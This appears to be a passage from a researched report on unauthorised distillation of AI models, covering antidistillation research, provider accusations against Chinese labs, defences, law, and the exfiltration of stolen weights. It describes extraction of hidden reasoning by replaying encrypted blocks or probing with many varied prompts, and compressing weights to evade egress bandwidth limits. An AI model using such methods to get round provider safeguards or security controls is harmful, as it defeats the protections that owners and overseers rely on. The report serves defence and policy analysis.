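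A secondary experiment by Javaheri and colleagues supports this explanation. They had their own teachers answer the 1,000 questions from s1, then trained students of two sizes on the answers. The 7-billion-weight student improved from 82.3% to 88.7% on GSM8K, almost matching the 89.0% it reached with their usual set of questions. The student with half a billion weights went from 35.6% to 35.0%, although the usual set raised it to 45.1%. The small student also had a weaker teacher, so size may not be the only cause of the difference, but a thousand examples seem to be enough only for a model that can already solve most of the problems.

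How much a student learns also depends on the task. It can't deduce who sang a song from answers about other songs, so it has to have seen each fact, but a method for solving equations works on many new problems. The 2023 training data was mainly general conversations, few of which explained how to do the tasks in the tests. The 2025 data contained long solutions to problems like those in the tests, so it was closer to the targeted imitation that had already worked in 2023. The later results don't overturn the earlier finding that a student learns little about subjects its training data doesn't cover.

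### Altering the answers to spoil the copy

Because traces are such good training material, researchers have looked for ways to make them less useful to a student. A language model usually has several acceptable next tokens to choose from. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) made the teacher favour the ones that would most harm a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it tests the tokens on a small model of its own, called the proxy. Checking the effect of each token directly would mean training the proxy on it and then repeating a long test, for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

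1. They calculate once how each of the proxy's weights affects its loss on a set of problems. They then make a second copy of the proxy with every weight moved slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so this copy is a little worse at the problems.
2. For each possible next token, they compare the probabilities from the two copies. If the worse copy gives the token a higher probability, then training on that token would move the original proxy towards the worse copy.
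3. They add a multiple of this difference to the teacher's score for the token and draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The difference is Δ = [ln p(worse proxy) − ln p(proxy)] / ε, where ε is the size of the shift in the weights. The teacher's new score for a token is (ln p(teacher))/τ + λΔ, where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two words a 50% chance each, and λΔ is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The first word then becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second, with probabilities of 73% and 27%.

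The extra computation is modest for a large model. Each token requires a forward pass through both copies of the proxy. For a proxy with 3 billion weights, the two passes together take about 12 billion FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 needs per token.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher, a 3-billion-weight Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-weight Llama student. The defence worked even though the proxy and student came from different model families. The teacher still got about 70% of its answers right, but training on its traces made the student less accurate than it was before. Raising the temperature can also spoil traces, but doing the same damage that way reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

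Customers would notice the alterations. In one example, a teacher with 71% accuracy was asked a question about selling paintings. Its trace opened by repeating the word "fiber" several times and stating that the model only handled a certain type of computer request, and the correct answer came after that. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports ungrammatical text and repeating loops, and proposes a version that is harder to detect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that switch language in the middle of an English question, and argues that tests of such defences should check whether the reasoning is still readable as well as whether the answer is right.

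Another approach rewrites the teacher's finished reasoning traces without changing the teacher itself. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this method was effective against students with up to 32 billion weights.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

Every earlier test of defences that Javaheri and colleagues knew of measured the student immediately after distillation. They argue that a serious rival would then use reinforcement learning, because the two together give the best results. A 3-billion-weight Llama model they trained averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after both.

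They attribute this to how each method changes the range of answers a model gives. Distillation spreads probability over many of the teacher's ways of solving a problem, which gives the student a chance at problems it almost never solved before but also allows mistakes. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on attempts that succeed, so it needs some successes to start with. A student that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. If poor-quality traces raise its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%.

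This suggests that altered traces might still be good enough. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own accuracy by about 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. They also tried the two lower strengths on a second student. The table shows each student's average score on the three tests.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
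|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Slightly altered | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mildly altered | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Heavily altered | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students trained on slightly and mildly altered traces caught up completely with the one trained on unaltered traces, and the researchers conclude that the defence can give a false sense of security. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even the student trained on unaltered traces ended up only 0.3 points ahead of the one with no distillation, which left almost no benefit for the defence to prevent. Distillation did have a small lasting benefit on Minerva, one of the harder test sets, where these three distilled students all scored about 39% and the undistilled one 36.9%.

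With Llama, by contrast, distillation added 3.6 points, and the students trained on altered traces finished below the one that had no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the defence can sometimes work, though they suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. Their stronger objection is that the defence also makes the model less accurate for every paying customer. A provider would be unlikely to accept a 10% loss of accuracy, and weaker settings had no noticeable effect on the Llama student.

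### Rebuilding traces from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether a copier could rebuild a full trace from the summary commercial providers normally show. They gave the question and summary to a small, ordinary model, called the expander, and asked it to write a natural solution. They then trained a student on these rebuilt traces.

They first tried this with an open-weight teacher, whose full traces they could use for comparison. The student was again the 3-billion-weight Llama model, and the scores below were measured after reinforcement learning.

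| Traces used for distillation | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt from summaries, second round | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After one round of training, the rebuilt traces worked about as well as the full ones on the two harder sets. They were much worse on GSM8K, the easiest set, until the researchers repeated both distillation and reinforcement learning with harder questions. The rebuilt traces then fell about two points behind on the harder sets, so the full traces may contain something that the summaries lose.

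The student needed the teacher's information in the form of a complete solution. Solutions that the expander wrote without the summaries gave no benefit after reinforcement learning, so the expander did not supply the gain itself. Training on the unexpanded summaries gave no lasting benefit either.

The researchers then trained students on summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, after reinforcement learning, these students performed similarly to students trained on full traces, which the researchers had extracted with Panfilov and colleagues' method. They had no full Gemini traces to compare, because Google had already blocked that method.

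These experiments are small and test only mathematics. Limited computing power kept reinforcement learning to students with no more than 3 billion weights. The evidence on summaries also comes from a single student model. Qwen students ended up equally good with or without distillation first, and the Gemma and Falcon models tested were too weak to learn from the method. A rival company would use a far larger student and would probably want other skills too, such as programming over many steps.

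Larger models may also respond differently to distillation and reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's test on AIME, distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. Javaheri and colleagues compared two other models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, and the one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. But both scores are close to the maximum, so the easier tests leave little room to tell the models apart.

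### Which defences may hold

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that providers can stop distillation by changing individual answers. A trace or summary with enough information to help a customer probably has enough to train a student model. For example, a researcher who asks for a proof needs all the steps that a copier would need. Javaheri and colleagues also expect subtle changes of wording to fail, because a copier can have another model rephrase the text. People already defeat many hidden watermarks in AI-generated writing this way.

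They are more hopeful about refusing requests in a few dangerous fields. For example, a provider that refuses advanced cybersecurity questions gives a copier no answers to learn that skill from, but honest customers also lose the service. Summaries are still worthwhile because they can hide private information and make the copier do extra work, though that work is small compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

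The researchers see more promise in examining many queries together. A single mathematics question looks the same whether a student or a rival company sends it, but thousands of related questions may reveal a plan to collect training data. Copiers can hide the link between their queries by spreading them over many accounts, and Javaheri and colleagues believe that providers can so far detect such campaigns only after the copiers have the data.

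## Reports of unauthorised distillation and providers' defences

Most public information about unauthorised distillation comes from American companies that accuse rivals of copying their models. These companies have records of who sent which queries but publish only summaries, so outsiders can only partly check their claims. US agencies have made the same accusations, and Chinese officials reject them.

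### The accusations of February 2026

The dispute goes back to DeepSeek's R1. Sam Altman accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train it, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models.

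| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Specific grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, image understanding | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
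| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers that run large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

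DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked for the reasoning that might have led to them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

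OpenAI had written to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and described Chinese companies hiding behind third-party routing services. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had gone from just collecting reasoning traces to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning, and training on which of two answers is better.

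Google published a report on distillation in the same month. It described similar activity but did not name the companies responsible, according to CNAS (2026), a US national security think tank.

### Larger campaigns later in the year

Anthropic soon reported larger figures. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, it reported much higher numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

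| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, more than 11 times the February total. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

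Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. This gave Moonshot realistic questions as well as answers, but it also exposed its customers' data. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed working passwords and internal code, believing they were using Kimi.

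Both companies also recovered hidden reasoning by replaying encrypted blocks in new conversations, exploiting the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues reported. OpenAI saw a similar attempt in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, which peaked on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that a single group was behind all the requests. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

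Some companies avoided querying Claude themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with it. MiniMax set up a reseller under a different name. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect customers' conversations. A provider can hardly detect this kind of collection from the queries, because real customers write them for their own reasons.

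The evidence that such campaigns took place is fairly good. Two competing providers reported the same method in the same month, both linked it to Moonshot, and independent researchers had shown that it worked. The count for each company is less certain because resellers serve many clients, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba also used. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting exports of AI chips to China.

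### What the US agencies claim

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. But he said they could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September goes much further. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They base the "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak support, because a company could send many queries and still get most of its model's ability from its own training.

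The agencies' "billions of tokens" could mean very different amounts. Five billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, while several hundred billion would be a large data set for the later stages of training.

In the advisory, the agencies list 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until that August and September, so neither can have contributed to the original R1.

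Later versions of V3 could explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the name for several releases, and it could have trained V3.2, which came out in December 2025, on outputs from both American models. But that doesn't explain R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025, and it doesn't fit the agencies' own dates for the distillation, late 2024 to mid-2025. The agencies may have merged records from different periods.

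The error matters most for the agencies' objection to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which applies only to the original V3 of December 2024. Of the 12 models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Most of the list is therefore irrelevant to that figure, though DeepSeek could still have used the models that were available.

The list for Moonshot has a different flaw because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose answers Moonshot could have collected without an OpenAI account.

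### Denials and counter-accusations

PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander". China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the issue to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, but the agencies later claimed that it had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to journalists when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in September, according to Internazionale's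 *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

If DeepSeek's report on R1 is accurate, R1-Zero learned to reason at length from its own scored attempts, without another company's reasoning traces. But R1-Zero started from V3, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using answers from American models to train V3 as well.

American companies also train on Chinese models' answers. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a *South China Morning Post* report that Tom's Hardware cites. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines could use it without false accounts. The example is evidence against the suggestion that only weak companies learn from rivals' models, but not against the charge of fraud.

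Critics also point out that American developers trained on other people's books and web pages without permission. That makes the developers' complaint look inconsistent, though it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns happened.

### How much distillation explains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined the February figures and argued that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of how much a company gained. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on its next model and probably came from a small team.

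Lambert took the other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model learns from sample answers. Lambert considered ten times that amount reasonable, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably.

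However, some teachers' answers make a student worse, so having the data doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lambert also argued that a rival's answers can't replace the attempts a model has to generate itself in reinforcement learning. He concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training.

Later reports weaken part of this argument. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in two weeks of July are about 80 times the number Lambert considered negligible. Claude can also help with reinforcement learning without supplying the attempts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge answers, and Alibaba used it to help build simulated environments for training its models.

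But the newer figures also support his point that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefits. In most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June, Claude cleaned up text that Zhipu had already collected. Other requests came from staff who used Claude as an ordinary programming assistant. Such an exchange may save an engineer an hour, but it doesn't directly teach the company's model anything.

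Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic says its research found that distillation brings large improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It says the research also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity from exchanges that contain little about those subjects.

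OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same pre-trained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer normally sees, including summaries of the reasoning. At first, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better in cybersecurity tests. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both models could use the most computation tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. With less computation, the copy trained on summaries did better. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments also suggested that reinforcement learning reduces the advantage of training on the exact reasoning.

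The evidence therefore supports the claim that distillation helped these companies, probably most with coding and tool use, but it doesn't show that they would have failed without it. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

### What 16 million exchanges would cost

A rough calculation shows why a rival would want to buy answers even at full price. Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange gives a total of 160 billion to 400 billion tokens. The calculation uses prices close to Anthropic's list prices in early 2026: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, its mid-priced model, and $5 and $25 for the more capable Opus.

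| Model and mix of tokens | 10,000 tokens per exchange | 25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, all input | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Sonnet, half input and half output | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Opus, half input and half output | $2.4 million | $6.0 million |
| Opus, all output | $4.0 million | $10.0 million |

The first and last rows are extremes, since every exchange has both input and output. A coding assistant usually takes in far more text than it produces, so the actual mix may be closer to the first row. Discounts for repeated input would lower the cost further.

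MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, which would have cost between $0.4 million and $8.1 million on the same assumptions. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, so the exchanges would have cost at most 6% of that. The true cost was probably lower, because the companies bought shared subscriptions in bulk and some resellers paid with stolen cards.

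Training on the answers is cheaper still. For a model with as many active parameters as V3, one pass over 400 billion tokens would take 2.7% of the computation used to pre-train V3 and cost about $140,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of the remaining cost is in preparing the data, testing what works and building a good starting model.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost much more, between $23 million and $57 million at Opus prices, assuming equal amounts of input and output. That is not a trivial sum, but it is far less than the cost of developing the model that produced the output.

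### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

Providers now put most of their effort into protecting reasoning traces. The encrypted blocks that Panfilov and colleagues exploited still pass through customers' software, so Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted how anyone can reuse them.

Anthropic counters this with a set of rules it calls *Preserved thinking*. When a customer's software sends back an encrypted block, the API checks that everything before the block is the same as when Claude produced the block. This covers the earlier messages, the tools available to Claude and the developer's standing instructions. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option. A copier therefore can't insert a new instruction into the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal its earlier reasoning.

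On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the rules so far apply only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, they apply to all API accounts. Some of the newer models also reject blocks from accounts not linked to the one that created them, which makes it harder for a banned copier to move its collection to a new account.

OpenAI has introduced similar limits. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker protections can't read it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI tested these defences with automated attackers that changed their approach after failures. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request,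 the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

These are large reductions, but OpenAI designed both the defence and the test. A persistent attacker can also get past a defence that blocks most attempts. In one campaign that Anthropic describes, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the techniques that worked on a larger scale. At a 0.2% success rate, about 24 of 12,000 attempts would work.

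### Finding and banning copiers

Both companies use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all focused on the same skill.

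Providers look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and matching schedules. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail the check. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

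A ban does little harm to a reseller that can open new accounts cheaply. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all at once.

As a further defence, the US agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. Ordinary customers would still get normal answers, which avoids the main weakness of the altered traces that Savani and colleagues tested. But a provider could use this defence only after identifying a copier, and a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such changes.

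Refusing to help with particular subjects can work better. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker protections. One provider's defence may therefore move the copying elsewhere. To prevent this, OpenAI and Anthropic share signs of suspicious activity with other developers.

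### Anthropic's claim of success and what it costs customers

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new measures had cut the reasoning tokens copiers extracted by about 90% to 99%. It also claimed that its system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Anthropic made these measurements on its own platform, and no independent auditor has confirmed them, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who evaded detection would make the figures look better. The figures also leave out copying from other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

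Even a 99% reduction might leave enough data to be useful. It would cut Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day to 30,000, which in 27 days would exceed the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into six smaller models. Collecting hundreds of billions of tokens at that rate would be much harder.

Anthropic's new rules can also cause problems for honest customers. Programmers often shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, or change the available tools halfway through, and both can now cause errors. Affected customers have to either rewrite their software or drop the old reasoning. If they drop it, Claude may write many more tokens to make up for it, which raises their bill.

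Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but customers blocked by mistake can also have to pay it. If the 0.1% limit applies to individual requests, the filters could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million honest ones.

Anthropic also loses sales, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid usage. At an average price of $9 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $9 million.

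### What the law covers

A provider's clearest legal claim is breach of contract, because its terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to train competing models. Providers have had such terms for several years. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers in the United States used to worry about them, but says providers took no action against smaller model builders. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, and a company that buys conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms.

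US copyright law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. It protects works by human authors, and a model's answer usually has no human author, except for any parts the customer wrote. A student model trained on those answers also doesn't contain a copy of the teacher's weights. A provider that sued for infringement would face another difficulty if it had defended its own training on books and articles as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

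Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Providers sell their models' answers to anyone who accepts their terms, so those answers are hard to call secret. A trade-secret claim might be stronger for reasoning that a provider encrypts and a copier recovers by a trick.

How someone copying a model gets access to it may matter more legally than what they do with its answers. Paying with stolen cards or using stolen API keys is a crime whatever the purpose. But laws against fraud and theft would not apply to a company that used its real name and paid its bills, even if it trained a rival model on every answer.

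In its April memorandum on distillation, the White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, and it was exploring ways to hold foreign organisations accountable, according to ASIS International. The US government's September advisory on distillation makes recommendations to companies but doesn't give them new legal rights.

OpenAI and Anthropic sent Congress their accusations, and Toner (2026) discussed distillation in testimony to the Senate's judiciary committee in April. A broad ban on training on answers from another company's model could also prohibit Thinking Machines' use of an open Chinese model. A narrower law against fraudulent access would not affect that use, but it might not cover the trade in customers' conversations either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that before imposing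 new restrictions, policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat they want to prevent.

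## How fast a stolen weight file can leave a data centre

Someone who steals the weight file doesn't need to collect the model's answers. But the file is large, and a thief who breaks in over a network has to send it out through the owner's connection before anyone stops the transfer.

### File sizes and transfer times

At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries one gigabit per second moves 125 megabytes per second and would take about an hour and a half to transfer the file.

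Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) bases its calculations on a larger model, roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights.

| Model | Storage per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 byte | 671 GB | 1 hour 29 minutes |
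| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 bits | 336 GB | 45 minutes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 byte | About 1,000 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| GPT-4-like example | 2 bytes | 3,600 GB | 8 hours |

These times apply only if the thief can use the whole line and nobody limits the transfer. At 100 gigabits per second, copying V3 out of the data centre would take less than a minute.

### Why size still helps the owner

A server running a language model needs to send out only text, which takes up little space. At about 4.5 bytes per token, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's service generated on one day in February 2025 come to roughly 750 GB, or an average of 70 megabits per second for the entire service. DeepSeek used the equivalent of about 227 servers with eight chips each, so each server sent out about 3.3 GB of text that day. Transferring the 671 GB weight file from one server would equal about 200 days of its normal output,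 which is easy to notice.

The owner can also cap each server's outgoing traffic at what its customers need. A thief who controlled one server would then need at least 200 days to send out the file, even if customers received nothing in the meantime. A thief who controlled every server would need only about 21 hours, because the servers together send customers more data in a day than the file contains.

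Brown and colleagues credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with proposing such limits, and with suggesting that the owner compress outgoing text so that the limits can be lower. Pictures and sound make low limits harder to keep. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who reads ten pages a day receives 30 kilobytes, while one picture takes 1.5 megabytes and half an hour of video takes more than a gigabyte. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce pictures and sound, so that the machines holding its weights send out only text.

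Anthropic introduced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as a preliminary and experimental control, one of more than 100 new security measures. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and the security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic hasn't published the limits themselves, but it said it expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems in other ways would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

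### Compressing weights for theft

A thief can shorten the transfer by shrinking the file first. Providers already quantise their models, but only as far as the model can still produce good answers quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, because they need to be restored only once. Slow decompression is acceptable, and so is some further training to repair the damage.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight Qwen models. They replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, then trained the restored model on ordinary text and sample conversations. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

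| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

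The smaller model scored nearly as high as the original at a fourteenth of the size. The knowledge behind that score didn't come from the repair training, because a model with random weights scored only 25.6% after the same training. Some of the damage doesn't show up in the exam score. Loss on general web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which is like guessing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 27.

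The larger model lost far more, possibly because the researchers repaired it with 50 million tokens instead of a billion. They still suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, the restored numbers stayed close to the originals. But they didn't test whether the restored model could answer questions, so their claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" goes well beyond what the exam scores support.

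At 1.15 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 would take up 96 GB and could be sent over a one-gigabit line in 13 minutes. That is a seventh of its size at one byte per weight, the starting point used here instead of two bytes. Repair training on a billion tokens would take about 180 GPU-hours, or $360 at $2 per hour, though a model hundreds of times larger than the one tested might need much more.

### What compression does to the transfer time

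Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the stolen data could leave only within ordinary customer traffic. The number of days is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of stolen data sent out per day. That amount depends on how much data each customer account receives, how many accounts the thief controls, and what share of the traffic can carry stolen data. The table uses their upper limits of 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the traffic, for the 1.8-trillion-weight model.

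| What customers receive | Uncompressed file | File 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and pictures | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, pictures and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, pictures, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's headline result, that compression cuts the time from months to days, applies to a service that sends pictures as well as text. The exam results also don't justify 32-fold compression without a clear loss of quality. With the 14-fold compression that the smaller Qwen model tolerated, the theft would take about 430 days over text alone and more than eight days with pictures.

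The researchers assume that the owner has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day. A theft lasting 188 days would then succeed 83% of the time, and one lasting 6,000 days only about 0.2% of the time. The weakest part of the calculation is that the daily chance stays the same however much data the thief moves, which the researchers acknowledge. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the owner's machines, which the owner might notice.

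### Protecting the weights themselves

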